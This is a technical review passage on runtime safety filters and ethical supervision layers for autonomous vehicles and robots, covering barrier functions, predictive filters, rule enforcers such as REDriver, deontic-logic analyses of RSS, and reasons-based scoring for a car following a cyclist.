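| 7 m | 1.7 m | −4.8 m/s² | −3.5 m/s² |
| 5.3 m | 0 | −6.0 m/s² | −6.0 m/s² |

A filter built on this condition chooses the permitted command closest to the planner's, by minimising (u − u_plan)². At 10 m with γ = 1, the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² if the planner commands a constant speed, but leaves the command unchanged if the planner is already braking at 3 m/s². When the filter controls steering as well as speed, it minimises the squared change in both, and a computer can usually solve this problem fast enough to do so in every control cycle.

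The constant γ determines how early the filter intervenes. For a car travelling at a steady 8 m/s, the filter starts to restrain it 13.3 m from the lane with γ = 1 and 9.3 m from the lane with γ = 2. Closer than 5.3 m at that speed, the condition requires braking harder than 6 m/s², which no available command can provide, so the filter needs a separate fallback.

This h would also stop the ego vehicle from ever making the turn. To allow a crossing, the designer needs a second function that is positive when the ego vehicle can clear the lane before the oncoming car arrives. The designer must then accept any state in which at least one of the two functions is positive. The dead zone described earlier is the set of states in which neither function is positive. The second function also decreases when the oncoming driver accelerates, whatever the ego vehicle does. The barrier condition can account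 for this only if the designer assumes a limit on that driver's acceleration.

### Predictive safety filters

Finding a suitable h is difficult for a car with many possible manoeuvres. A predictive safety filter avoids much of this work by searching at each step for an escape plan, which is a sequence of commands for the next few seconds that obeys the vehicle's physics, avoids every predicted obstacle and ends in a state known to be safe, such as stationary outside the lane. The filter chooses the sequence whose first command is closest to the planner's, so the planner's command goes through unchanged if it can begin such a sequence. The filter sends only the first command to the car, then repeats the search at the next step.

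If a later search fails, the car can still follow the rest of the last successful sequence. So the layer always has a fallback that was valid one step earlier, provided the first search succeeded and other road users have moved as predicted.

Suppose the ego vehicle is 6 m from the oncoming lane and travelling at 8 m/s, the filter runs every 0.1 seconds, and the gap in traffic is too small to cross. If the car holds its speed for one more step, it will be 5.2 m from the lane and need 5.3 m to stop. The filter must change the command, but braking at about 1 m/s² is enough for this step. In the next step, the car must brake at its full 6 m/s². Making the smallest correction now can thus require the largest one a tenth of a second later, leaving no margin for error. A designer can avoid this by penalising changes over the whole sequence of commands or by adding a safety margin, but the filter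 will then intervene earlier.

### Enforcing written rules

Distances and safe sets describe collisions well, but a driving system must also follow rules about lights, lanes and signals. In *REDriver*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) built a layer that enforces such rules on Baidu's Apollo. The user writes the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time, such as "the speed always stays below 90". Modules between Apollo's planner and controller, and between the controller and the vehicle, check each planned trajectory and the resulting commands.

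REDriver gives a trajectory a robustness score that measures how far it is from breaking a rule. If the limit is 90 km/h and the planned speed peaks at 85, the score is 5. If several conditions must all hold, the score is the lowest of their individual scores. REDriver intervenes when the score falls below a threshold θ, so it can act before a rule is broken. It finds the earliest point in the trajectory where this happens, calculates which variable, such as speed or position, would raise the score most for a given change, and changes that variable.

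In one REDriver example, the car is approaching a light that will turn red, and the plan takes it past the stop line. With θ = 10, the score first drops too low, to 6.15, six seconds ahead. REDriver moves the car's planned position for that moment back by 7.7 m and leaves the rest of the trajectory alone. The car would then have to average about 1.7 metres per second for the two seconds before that point and 8.3 for the two seconds after it. REDriver treats Apollo's modules as black boxes, so it doesn't adjust the other variables to match. It relies on Apollo to replan and on repeated small corrections. That may be adequate when the car is approaching a stop line. When the car is halfway across a junction, a safety layer would need to check that it can drive the repaired trajectory.

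Sun and colleagues tested REDriver in simulated scenarios that reliably make Apollo break Chinese traffic law, repeating each one 100 times. At its best threshold, the share of runs that obeyed the law rose by 56 percentage points for the traffic-light rules in Article 38, 30 points for lane changes and 44 for one of the speed limits. Several other rules could not be tested because the simulator lacked features such as working fog lights. The results for Apollo 7.0 at three junctions also show the effect of the threshold:

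| Junction | Lawful runs, Apollo alone | Lawful runs, best θ | Lawful runs, θ = 1.0 | Trajectories changed, θ = 0.9 | Trajectories changed, θ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 99 | 80 | 7% | 17% |
| Single-direction | 18 | 96 | 35 | 4% | 43% |
| T-junction | 45 | 55 | 43 | 8% | 52% |

Performance dropped suddenly at θ = 1.0 because many lawful trajectories score exactly 1, and REDriver began to repair them unnecessarily. The table reports gains for the best of 13 thresholds, on scenarios chosen because Apollo fails them, so it is weak evidence of how much REDriver would improve ordinary driving.

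At the double-lined and single-direction junctions, Apollo failed because it stopped at green lights when it had room to cross. REDriver corrected this by making the car go, and the average trip through the double-lined junction fell from 71 seconds to about 45. REDriver helped much less at the T-junction, partly because Apollo's own emergency stop command takes priority over the trajectory. REDriver's checks took under 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12.

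### An enforcer on a simulated highway

In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues combined written rules with the RSS distance for the ABZ 2025 case study. Their enforcer is an Abstract State Machine, a formal model made of rules that each make a change when a condition holds. A learned agent chooses whether to speed up, slow down, hold its speed or change lane, and the enforcer can replace that choice. The main rule slows the car if the gap to the car in front is below the RSS distance. Other rules speed the car up when the gap is much larger than necessary, or move it into the right-hand lane when that lane is free.

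The tests used an ordinary agent and an adversarial one trained with rewards for crashing. Each run lasted up to 100 simulated seconds, and the agent made one or two decisions a second.

| Agent and road | Crashes without the enforcer | Crashes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one lane | 0 of 100 runs | 0 of 300 |
| Ordinary, three lanes | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Adversarial, one lane | 100 of 100 | 0 of 300 |
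| Adversarial, three lanes | 100 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

The total fell from 210 crashes to 1, but 200 of the 210 involved the agent trained to crash. The best evidence for realistic use comes from the ordinary agent on three lanes, whose crashes fell from 10 to none. Even there, the enforcer changed almost half of the agent's decisions. The one remaining crash happened at one decision a second, when the simulator's list of the four nearest vehicles omitted a car directly ahead.

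A stricter version of the distance rule assumed that the ego vehicle was at top speed and the car in front was stationary. It also prevented every crash, but with the ordinary agent the ego vehicle covered only about 80 m in 100 seconds, compared with almost 1 km without the enforcer. Once the car in front was out of range, the enforcer switched off, and the agent slowed to a stop by itself.

The enforcer also switches off during a lane change, so that it works only from a stable reading of the car's state. It can therefore check a lane change before it starts but can't interrupt one. This matters more because its rule for keeping right takes priority over braking. If the gap ahead is too small and the right-hand lane looks free, the enforcer orders a lane change instead of slowing down. The simulator reports only vehicles in front, so this rule can't detect a car approaching from behind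 in that lane.

Bombarda and colleagues used a model checker, a program that proves properties of a formal model, to show that a single-lane version of the enforcer always orders the car to slow down when the gap is too small. The proof covers the enforcer's choice of action, but whether slowing down prevents a collision depends on the RSS assumptions and the sensor data.

### Obligations that change during a manoeuvre

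Temporal logic can express the rule that a car must not enter the oncoming lane, but it does not by itself specify what the car should do once it is there. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) and *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) analyse RSS using the philosopher John Horty's dominance act utilitarianism, a deontic logic, which is a logic of obligation and permission.

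This logic represents the future as a branching tree. Each complete branch has a value, and an action limits which branches can still happen. One action dominates another if it leads to better results whatever the other agents do. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it, and an agent ought to ensure something if every optimal action guarantees it.

In their example, a car is behind a slower one on a two-way road. Staying behind has the higher value because it rules out a head-on collision, so the car ought not to overtake. If it pulls out anyway, the values of the available actions change, and it ought to return to its lane within two time steps. This new obligation also follows from the values of the actions, so there is no need for a separate rule for a car that has broken the first obligation. A check during execution needs this kind of reasoning because a condition that was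 right at the start of a manoeuvre may be wrong in the middle of it.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas derive two undesirable consequences from RSS, one of which concerns right of way. A natural way to formalise the rule is that a car must either not proceed or have been given right of way by everyone else. But a car skidding on a wet road can't avoid proceeding, so it becomes obliged to make everyone else give way, which it can't do. The same problem can arise in an ordinary turn, once the car can no longer stop before the oncoming lane.

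They reword the rule so that a car that has not been granted right of way must not proceed. This doesn't seem to solve the problem, because the new rule is logically equivalent to "be granted right of way or don't proceed", and a car that cannot stop can satisfy that only by having right of way. Their treatment of rear-end collisions suggests a better repair. There, the car must not deliberately cause a collision, and in this logic an action is deliberate only if the agent had an alternative. A similar right-of-way rule would no longer require the impossible, but it wouldn't specify what a car that cannot stop should do next, so a layer would still need a rule for that case.

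The other consequence, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas argue, is that RSS permits a car to facilitate accidents between other vehicles. RSS makes the car check its distance from each other vehicle separately, and does not cover collisions between two other vehicles. A car that brakes repeatedly may make the driver behind brake too, and a third car may then hit that driver. RSS allows the first car not to refrain from contributing to such an accident, and in this logic failing to refrain from something is equivalent to doing it.

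The inference is valid but covers fewer cases than this conclusion suggests. In this logic, a car brings about an accident only if its action guarantees the accident whatever anyone else does. In the braking example, the third driver could usually have kept a longer gap or braked in time. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas assume that the car's action is enough to bring about the accident. The concern still matters in practice because an interruption is often this kind of sudden braking.

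Changing RSS to cover third parties would be difficult. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a small change that would require a front car to accelerate when another approaches fast from behind. The front car might then have to accelerate for the vehicle behind it and brake for the one ahead. The current rules avoid such contradictions because they apply to each pair of cars separately, and the car can follow the strictest of the limits. A rule about chains of vehicles would need more computation and a new proof. The existing duty to take evasive action doesn't cover third parties either, because it also checks the ego vehicle against only one other vehicle at a time.

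The 2021 paper does resolve a different problem, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas had introduced in their own formalisation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that a car need not wait for a perfect gap before changing lane. In 2020, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalised this as an obligation not to wait, so a car sometimes had to force its way in. The 2021 paper makes it a permission, which lets a cautious car wait.

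### What each trigger assumes about other road users

RSS explicitly assumes that the front car brakes no harder than b_max and doesn't reverse, and that an oncoming driver who sees the danger brakes too. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) points out that the safety proof places constraints on every traffic participant, including those the designer does not control. Bombarda and colleagues' enforcer relies on the same assumptions about the car in front.

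Barrier functions and predictive filters have no built-in model of other drivers. With a barrier function, the designer has to assume a limit on how quickly other vehicles can change speed or direction. A predictive filter needs predictions of their positions over its whole planning horizon. If it uses a single predicted path for each vehicle, an unexpected move can invalidate its fallback. If it allows for every possible path, it will often interrupt needlessly, as Magdici and colleagues' cautious deadline would.

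REDriver takes Apollo's predictions as given and assumes the sensor data is accurate, although perception errors affect all of these triggers. It allows for unexpected behaviour by other road users only through the threshold θ, which is the same for a parked car and a cyclist about to swerve.

For the left turn, the 30.4 m gap calculated earlier assumes that the oncoming car holds its speed. Allowing for acceleration of 2 metres per second squared raises the gap to 34.6 m, and allowing for 3 raises it to 36.6 m. A safety layer that uses 36.6 m will interrupt some turns that would have ended safely, because most oncoming drivers do not accelerate towards a car crossing in front of them. Using 30.4 m, however, leaves no protection against a driver who does.

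## Ethical rules that screen an action before it begins

Most of the ethical layers researchers have designed so far evaluate the available options before the robot acts, as Arkin's governor for military robots did. Several could run again during a manoeuvre, but whether the result would be useful depends on how fast they run and which options they compare.

### Simulating each option first

Alan Winfield and colleagues built the consequence engine in the earlier example of a person walking towards a hole. It intercepts the robot's own choice of action, and scores a safe outcome 0 and a collision 4. Dennis and colleagues report how it performed on e-pucks, which are small, simple robots, with other e-pucks playing the humans. With one human, the robot diverted the human from the hole in every run. With two, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The rule was the same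 in both tests, but with two humans the result also depended on noise, on who moved first and on whether the robot had time to reach both.

The original robots scored each action with a weighted sum that covered progress towards the goal and danger to each party. Dennis and colleagues replaced the sum with an order of precedence. Their engine keeps the actions that are least bad for humans and, among those, the ones least bad for the robot. The robot then takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal. This order prevents any benefit to the robot from outweighing harm to a human, which a weighted sum could allow, depending on the weights.

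In the left turn, this procedure works well as long as one option is safe. When the ego vehicle is 5 m from the oncoming lane and the other car is 40 m away, continuing scores 0 and braking scores 4, so the car continues. When the other car is only 20 m away, the engine predicts a collision either way, and both options score 4 for everyone. Under the last criterion, the car then continues because that brings it closer to its destination. The scores do not distinguish a glancing contact from a side impact at 54 km/h. A finer scale would help, but the designer would then have to decide how much worse one crash is than another.

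Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, developed the idea into a general ethical layer. One module generates alternatives, another predicts their outcomes and a third evaluates them. The layer can then prohibit the robot's current behaviour or enforce a different one.

The test of the layer used two humanoid robots in a 3 by 2.5 m arena, with one robot standing in for a human. Each robot walked towards one of two tables, and the experimenters could designate either as dangerous. About once a second, the layer inferred which table the "human" was heading for from the direction of its gaze. It then evaluated five destinations for the robot it controlled: the two tables and three points along the human's expected path. For each destination, it predicted where both robots would end up, assuming that they walked in straight lines and stopped if they came within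 0.5 m of each other.

The layer scored each outcome with the formula

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the final distance in metres from the dangerous table. The score is 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 0.25 m and 0.92 at 0.5 m. The human counts as safe if q is above 0.75, which means a distance of more than about 0.36 m. If the human is safe and has given no order, the layer adds the robot's own score to the human's. Otherwise only the human's score counts. The robot therefore protects itself only when this costs the human nothing, in line with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which Vanderelst and Winfield used as a test case. If the best and worst options differ by more than 0.2, the layer sends the robot to the best one.

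This layer did interrupt actions under way. In one experiment, the robot set off towards the dangerous table, and the layer redirected it to the safe one. In another, the robot broke off its own errand to block the human's path, then resumed the errand once the human stopped.

However, the faster robot walked at no more than 0.08 metres per second, so it moved at most 8 cm between checks, which ran once a second. A car at 8 metres per second would move 8 m in that time. It could pass a check 10 m from the oncoming lane and be 2 m from it at the next, too close to stop, because it needs 7.7 m. A car's computer could run such a simple prediction far more often, but traffic calls for a more detailed one, which takes longer. Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledge this trade-off between detail and time.

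The 0.2 threshold would also work poorly for a car, because it ignores how good the current behaviour is. Suppose the current destination scores 0.90, another scores 0.92 and a third scores 0.10. The best and worst scores differ by 0.82, which exceeds the threshold, so the layer redirects the robot for a gain of 0.02. This matters little for a walking robot, but a car in the middle of a junction should change course only if the alternative is clearly better.

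### What a proof about an ethical agent covers

Dennis and colleagues wanted stronger evidence than a series of successful runs, so they rebuilt the consequence engine to let a model checker examine everything the engine might do in a small simulated world. The world was a 5 by 5 grid with a hole in the middle, a robot and two humans. Each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step. The checker proved that the robot always reaches its goal, but it could not prove that no human ever falls in, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the human in danger.

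It did prove that if the robot believes a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, the human never falls in. This held for both humans, partly because whenever both were in danger at once, the hole happened to block the way to one of them, so the robot never had to choose whom to save. Every move in this world also takes exactly one step, whatever its length. The robot is therefore never part-way to a square when a human changes direction, and the proof does not cover interruption.

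Dennis and Fisher went further in 2016 with Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster, in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*. Their agent controls an unmanned aircraft and may break the Rules of the Air to save lives. It orders its plans by their worst ethical violation, as Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel explain in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*. They verified that the agent runs a plan it knows to be unethical only if it has no ethical plan, and that it then picks the least unethical one.

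This guarantee depends on what the agent "knows", meaning its stored beliefs, which may be false. The proof also takes as given the ranking of violations, which people have to supply. And the agent can choose only from the plans it has, so if its designers left out a good one, the least unethical plan available may still be bad.

Suppose such an agent starts the left turn because it believes the gap is long enough, and the oncoming driver then accelerates. The car is in danger even though the agent chose exactly as the proof guarantees it will. The guarantee can help during the turn only if the agent chooses again with updated beliefs and has some plans that start from the middle of a junction.

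Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, accept part of this limit. They argue that in an unpredictable world nobody can prove that an agent always does the right thing, but one can prove that it acts for the right reasons. Their layer sits between the part of a robot's controller that sets tasks, such as moving to the fridge, and the part that turns tasks into movements. The layer simulates the tasks that the controller proposes. If all of them would let the human come too close to danger, it adds three more, each sending the robot to a point where it can block the human's path. Considering only a few alternatives keeps the robot responsive.

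When Asimov's laws do not settle the choice, the layer selects a point based on how close the human is to the danger. If the human is still far away, it gives priority to a point that the robot will reach well before the human, which leaves room for prediction errors. If the human is already close, it gives priority to the shortest walk, because the robot may fall over while walking. A layer for cars would need similar rules, since the best response early in a turn may be wrong a second later.

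The layer compares its options in pairs. If it ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, no option is best and its selection rule does not run. Designers can check for such cycles in advance. If they missed one, a moving car would presumably continue its previous task.

### Advice that the car can refuse

Alves, Dennis and Fisher, in *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*, propose an ethical layer specifically for cars. It is a design that they had yet to implement. One agent drives, another judges the ethics of the situation and sends recommendations, and a human must be ready to take over. The ethical agent uses these utilities:

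| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Other road users are safe | 10 |
| The passengers are safe | 10 |
| The car obeys the traffic rules | 9 |
| Minor damage to the car | −1 |
| Minor damage to something else, such as a traffic sign | −2 |

The values draw on Germany's ethics code for automated vehicles, which gives the protection of human life top priority.

In one example, the car approaches a junction on a green light while a pedestrian hurries across. Braking keeps the pedestrian safe and has a utility of 10. Driving on respects the traffic rules, since Alves and colleagues count stopping at a green light as breaking a rule, and has a utility of 9. The ethical agent recommends braking.

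The other example adds a car behind the autonomous vehicle. Braking still has a utility of 10 for the pedestrian's safety, but driving on now also has a utility of 10, for the passengers' safety. The ethical agent treats the tie as a dilemma, warns the human and tells the driving agent to hand over control.

The plans tie because each gets a single utility, which reflects who is safe but not how badly anyone else might be hurt. A pedestrian's death and a passenger's sore neck therefore count the same. Adding up the utilities would be worse, because driving on would score 19, for safe passengers and an obeyed rule, while braking would score 10. The agent would then recommend driving into the pedestrian.

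A handover also takes time, because the human has to notice the warning, understand the scene and act. Alves and colleagues do not say how long this takes. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 m in two seconds. In the left turn, a layer at the 10 m mark had 0.28 seconds to decide, which is far too short for any handover. The German code requires the vehicle to enter a "safe condition" autonomously in an emergency, and handing an unprepared person control of a car that is about to hit someone does not achieve that. The design therefore needs a rule for what the car does until the human has control.

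Even when the ethical agent's recommendation is clear, the driving agent can accept it, ask for a different plan or dismiss it. It has this freedom because the recommended plan may create a conflict that the ethical agent has missed. Each exchange of messages takes time, though, and the ethical layer can report a problem but cannot guarantee an interruption, because the driving agent can dismiss its advice.

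In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) tested how a car behaves when it follows only part of the advice it receives. Their program, RoTRA, contains 313 rules based on the UK Highway Code. The car sends RoTRA its beliefs (for example, that the light is red), its intentions and whether it is in an emergency. RoTRA finds every matching rule and returns the actions, labelled "must" if the law requires them and "should" if the Code only recommends them.

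In a simulated grid of roads, one car obeyed all the advice. Another, which Collenette and colleagues call "morally bankrupt", obeyed only the "must" advice and otherwise tried to finish as fast as possible.

| Situation | Car that obeys all advice | Car that obeys only "must" advice |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | Obeys the light | Obeys the light |
| Overtaking | Overtakes safely and returns to the left lane | Overtakes safely but stays in the overtaking lane |
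| Right turn across oncoming traffic | Waits for traffic to pass, then turns | Turns in front of the traffic |

British traffic keeps to the left, so this right turn is equivalent to the left turn discussed so far. Collenette and colleagues describe behaviour but give no counts of runs or collisions, so the test shows that "should" advice matters but not how much. The overtaking result is the most relevant to interruption because the advice to return to the left lane applies only once the manoeuvre is under way.

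The "must" rules included driving with care and consideration for others. The second car broke these rules too when it turned in front of oncoming traffic, because the program does not define what care or consideration requires. An agent can pass verification against every "must" rule and still drive badly if some of those rules have no precise meaning.

RoTRA recommends actions but does not check whether they conflict with each other, and it leaves the final decision to the car. A query took about a millisecond on a desktop computer, so a car could repeat it many times during a turn. A car that also asked for advice about its next predicted state behaved no differently from one that obeyed all advice. Collenette and colleagues explain that this is because many rules already depend on what the driver intends to do, which forces the car to look ahead.

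### Judging a whole plan and judging its parts

To overtake on a two-way road, a car has to enter the oncoming lane, which exposes people to the risk of a head-on collision. An ethical layer that evaluated each action separately might never allow this. Lindner and colleagues argue that an ethical check should therefore consider the whole plan, since an early step that makes things worse may be necessary for a better result.

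They turn several moral principles into tests of a plan. Their deontological principle forbids any plan that contains an action bad in itself. Their utilitarian principle permits a plan only if no other reachable final state has a higher total utility. Their do-no-harm principle forbids a plan if it ends with a harm the agent could have avoided by leaving out some of the actions.

The utilitarian and do-no-harm tests evaluate only a plan's final state, so they permit a plan that causes harm and later repairs it. To rule out such plans, the modeller has to add a fact that records the harm and stays true after the repair.

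For the same reason, these tests can approve a manoeuvre that is dangerous to interrupt. A completed overtake ends with everyone safe, so it passes the do-no-harm test. But if the car abandons the plan after the first action, it is in the oncoming lane, an outcome the test does not cover. The test uses shorter versions of the plan only to check whether they would avoid a harm that the full plan causes. It does not check whether leaving out the return to the lane would cause a new harm. A check for interruption would have to evaluate the state and the available fallback at each point where the plan might break off.

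Such a check could also need fewer comparisons. A plan of ten actions has only nine points between actions, but the do-no-harm test may require checking 1,024 combinations of actions to keep or leave out. Lindner and colleagues prove that the do-no-harm test is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case as plans grow longer. The utilitarian test is at least as hard because it requires checking every state the agent could reach. The deontological test takes one pass through the plan. These are worst-case results, and a car with three possible fallbacks has a much smaller problem.

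The do-no-harm principle always permits an agent to do nothing. If a layer applied the principle afresh while a car was already rolling towards a pedestrian, it would allow the car not to brake. Lindner and colleagues also formalise a stricter principle, based on Asimov's first law, which forbids a plan if any alternative would have prevented one of the harms the plan ends with. This principle would require the car to brake. But in the trolley problem, where a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, it forbids both diverting the trolley and doing nothing, so a layer that used it would need another rule for such cases.

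Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, make a similar objection to ethical governors, which they call "myopic" because they consider only the immediate action. Their alternative builds ethics into the calculation of a policy, which assigns an action to every state. The planner looks for the policy π that has the highest expected value V and also satisfies a moral principle ρ:

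maximise V(π), subject to ρ(π)

The principle is separate from the value, so the car cannot breach the principle to make a faster journey unless the principle itself allows this. Svegliato and colleagues give three simplified versions, named after ethical theories. Under "divine command theory", the car must have no chance of entering a forbidden state. Under "prima facie duties", its expected total penalty for neglecting duties must stay within a tolerance. Under "virtue ethics", it may do only what a moral exemplar did in the same state.

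They tested these on simulated trips through a city, in which the car chose its route and speed. The "price of morality" is how much worse the car performed, mainly in travel time, than one with no ethical constraint:

| Constraint | Price of morality over three trips |
|---|---|
| Never exceed the speed limit | 15–20% |
| Also slow down when there are many pedestrians | 21–28% |
| Limit the penalty for neglected duties, low tolerance | 16–24% |
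| Limit the penalty for neglected duties, high tolerance | 7–19% |
| Imitate a cautious driver | 21–28% |
| Imitate a cautious driver who also avoids highways and crowded places | 30–94% |

With the high tolerance, the car used its allowance on the first road of one trip, where it sometimes exceeded the speed limit and did not slow down for heavy pedestrian traffic. If a designer adds a tolerance for rare conflicts between duties, the planner may use it to save time instead.

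In a small study, seven planning and robotics experts wrote the same moral requirements both as a constraint and as a change to the car's rewards. The constraint versions took an average of 24 minutes to write, and all of them worked as intended. The reward versions took an average of 45 minutes, and most were either too slow or broke the requirements.

This model has no states for the middle of a turn, although a policy could in principle specify what to do there. The car observes the pedestrian traffic once, when it enters a road. It then picks a speed and reaches the next location in a single "cruise" action, so the model cannot represent a pedestrian who steps out during that action. Adding such events would make an absolute ban on collisions almost impossible to satisfy, since in real traffic nearly every state carries some risk of one. When no policy meets the constraint, Svegliato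 and colleagues advise the developer to reconsider the design, which does not help a car already in the junction.

### Leaving the moral reasoning to people

In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) argue that a car cannot reason morally. In their view, a computer manipulates symbols without understanding what they refer to, and no calculation can capture a concept such as dignity. The car therefore makes no ethical decisions, although its actions have ethical effects. They compare it to a coffee machine that serves whomever its program selects. If the machine serves young men but never old women, people can reasonably call this discrimination, even though it has no concept of age or gender. Designers should constrain what such a machine does without pretending that it makes moral judgements.

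The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Bremner and colleagues say their robot need not be a full moral agent; its reasoning only has to take ethical considerations into account. Evans and colleagues' car also predicts outcomes, scores them and picks one, but they present the scores as human decisions, which people can inspect and revise.

Under Ethical Valence Theory, every road user has a claim to safety. People give each type of road user a weight, called a valence, and choose a profile, which is a rule for settling conflicts between claims. One profile favours the person with the highest valence unless this would put the passengers at severe risk. In normal driving, the weights make the car slow down for people with strong claims or keep its distance from them.

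If the car predicts that every action will lead to a collision, it ignores progress and compares the actions by expected harm. The harm to each person is their change in velocity in the crash multiplied by a vulnerability constant derived from injury risk. The car then weights this harm by the probability of each outcome.

This method could break the tie in the example with the car behind. Suppose the constant is 5 for a pedestrian and 1 for a passenger, and both have the same valence. If the car drives on, it changes the pedestrian's velocity by 8 metres per second, a harm of 40. If it brakes, the rear-end collision changes a passenger's velocity by 3 metres per second, a harm of 3. The car should therefore brake, and it can do so without waiting for a human decision.

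Another profile, based on John Rawls's theory of justice, minimises the largest expected harm to any one person, as long as the harm to everyone else stays below a danger threshold. The car must still obey the traffic code. It also must not swerve onto the pavement, because the people there had no part in the conflict.

The car switches to comparing harms only once it predicts that it cannot avoid a collision. This gives a moving car a rule for a situation that most of the other layers do not handle, but the rule comes too late to prevent the crash. A false prediction could also cause a needless crash, because the car would be choosing between collisions instead of avoiding them all.

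The valences are harder to defend than the harm formula. Evans and colleagues say valences should account for factors such as vulnerability and fairness, not how much society likes someone. Yet they list age and gender among the possible criteria, and one of their sample rules makes an exception for the death of a child. The German code that Alves and colleagues rely on prohibits biased distinctions between people in unavoidable accidents. Valences based only on the type of road user would be easier to reconcile with that code.

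Alves and colleagues leave a genuine dilemma to a person at the moment it arises, whereas Evans and colleagues want people to settle it beforehand. Only settling it beforehand is practical when there is a fraction of a second to decide, whether or not a machine can reason morally. This requires designers to work out whether the car may begin the turn and what it should do from each point in the turn.

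## Ethical supervision of a manoeuvre in progress

Two recent designs apply ethical criteria while a machine is acting. One scores a car's motion at every time step from the viewpoints of three groups of people, and requests a new plan when any score falls too low. The other compares the current situation with written rules and commands the response given in the matching rule. Its designers have tested it only on robots. Both are layers separate from the driving policy, unlike methods that train ethics into the policy itself.

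### Responding to human reasons

The design for cars is an attempt to implement the philosophical idea of meaningful human control in software. According to *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), the idea arose from concern that automated weapons might kill civilians without anyone being clearly responsible. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out two conditions for it in 2018. The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the people concerned. The tracing condition requires responsibility for the outcome to lead back to at least one person who designed, deployed or operated the system.

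A car can meet the tracking condition with nobody steering, as long as its behaviour changes when people's reasons change. Having a person in the driver's seat does not guarantee meaningful control either. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that meaningful control is hard to achieve in partly automated cars, where drivers must supervise an opaque system without strong training or a clear role.

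Reasons can also grow stronger during a manoeuvre. A cyclist may not mind a car following for two seconds but feel threatened after twenty. The decision to follow the cyclist would pass a single check at planning time, and only a check during execution could lead the vehicle to reconsider it.

### Scores for a car behind a cyclist

*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer that makes this kind of check. In the simulated scenario, a car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road and is not allowed to enter the oncoming lane. A companion paper, *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), adapts the scenario from a real case in which a Tesla stayed behind a cyclist on a no-passing road while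 a human driver overtook illegally.

The layer represents three parties. The policymaker wants the car to obey the lane rule, the cyclist wants to be safe and comfortable, and the driver wants to arrive soon. At every time step the layer calculates how well the car's motion satisfies each of them, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Score | Equals 1 while | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | the car is on its own side of the centre line | e^(−0.2x), where x is the distance over the line in metres |
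| Driver | the car has spent less than 10 s within 12 m of the cyclist, or is now further away | e^(−0.2(t − 10)), where t is the time spent within 12 m |
| Cyclist's comfort | the car has spent less than 5 s within 8 m, or is now further away | e^(−0.2(t − 5)), where t is the time spent within 8 m |
| Cyclist's safety | the car is more than 8 m away | e^(−0.2(8 − d)), where d is the distance in metres |

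The cyclist's overall score is comfort multiplied by safety. Both timers add up the total time spent close to the cyclist, so dropping back for a moment restores the score without resetting the timers. Suryana and colleagues chose exponential curves because people's sense of risk can change quickly once a limit is passed, and they based the time and distance limits on studies of drivers and cyclists.

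The safety score in the table follows the companion paper because equation 3 of the supervision paper has the sign reversed. The printed equation, e^(−0.2(d − 8)), rises above 1 as the car gets closer to the cyclist. At 3 m it gives 2.7, on a scale that is supposed to end at 1, while the companion paper's version gives 0.37. If the printed equation were used in code, the comfort score would be multiplied by a safety score above 1 and would have to fall further before the layer reacted. Each metre closer to the cyclist would delay the reaction by another second.

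The simulation probably used the correct sign, because Suryana and colleagues report that scores fell while the car was passing close to the cyclist.

### When the layer intervenes

The layer triggers replanning when any party's score falls below a threshold τ, which is 0.7 for all three. An exponential score with a constant of 0.2 reaches τ when the excess over the limit, in seconds or metres, is

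ln(1/τ) / 0.2

For τ = 0.7 this is 1.78. The driver's score therefore crosses the threshold after about 11.8 seconds of close following, and the cyclist's comfort score after about 6.8 seconds. Other thresholds would give these limits, taking each score by itself:

| Threshold | Driver: time within 12 m | Cyclist's comfort: time within 8 m | Cyclist's safety: distance | Policymaker: distance over the line |
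|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.5 s | 5.5 s | 7.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 0.7 | 11.8 s | 6.8 s | 6.2 m | 1.8 m |
| 0.5 | 13.5 s | 8.5 s | 4.5 m | 3.5 m |

In the simulation, the driver's score triggered replanning at 11.5 seconds. The formula does not quite reproduce this, because the driver's score at that moment would be 0.74 even if the car had been close to the cyclist from the start. A constant of 0.24 would account for the difference, but the paper gives 0.2. A discrepancy of 0.3 seconds is harmless behind a bicycle but could matter in the left turn.

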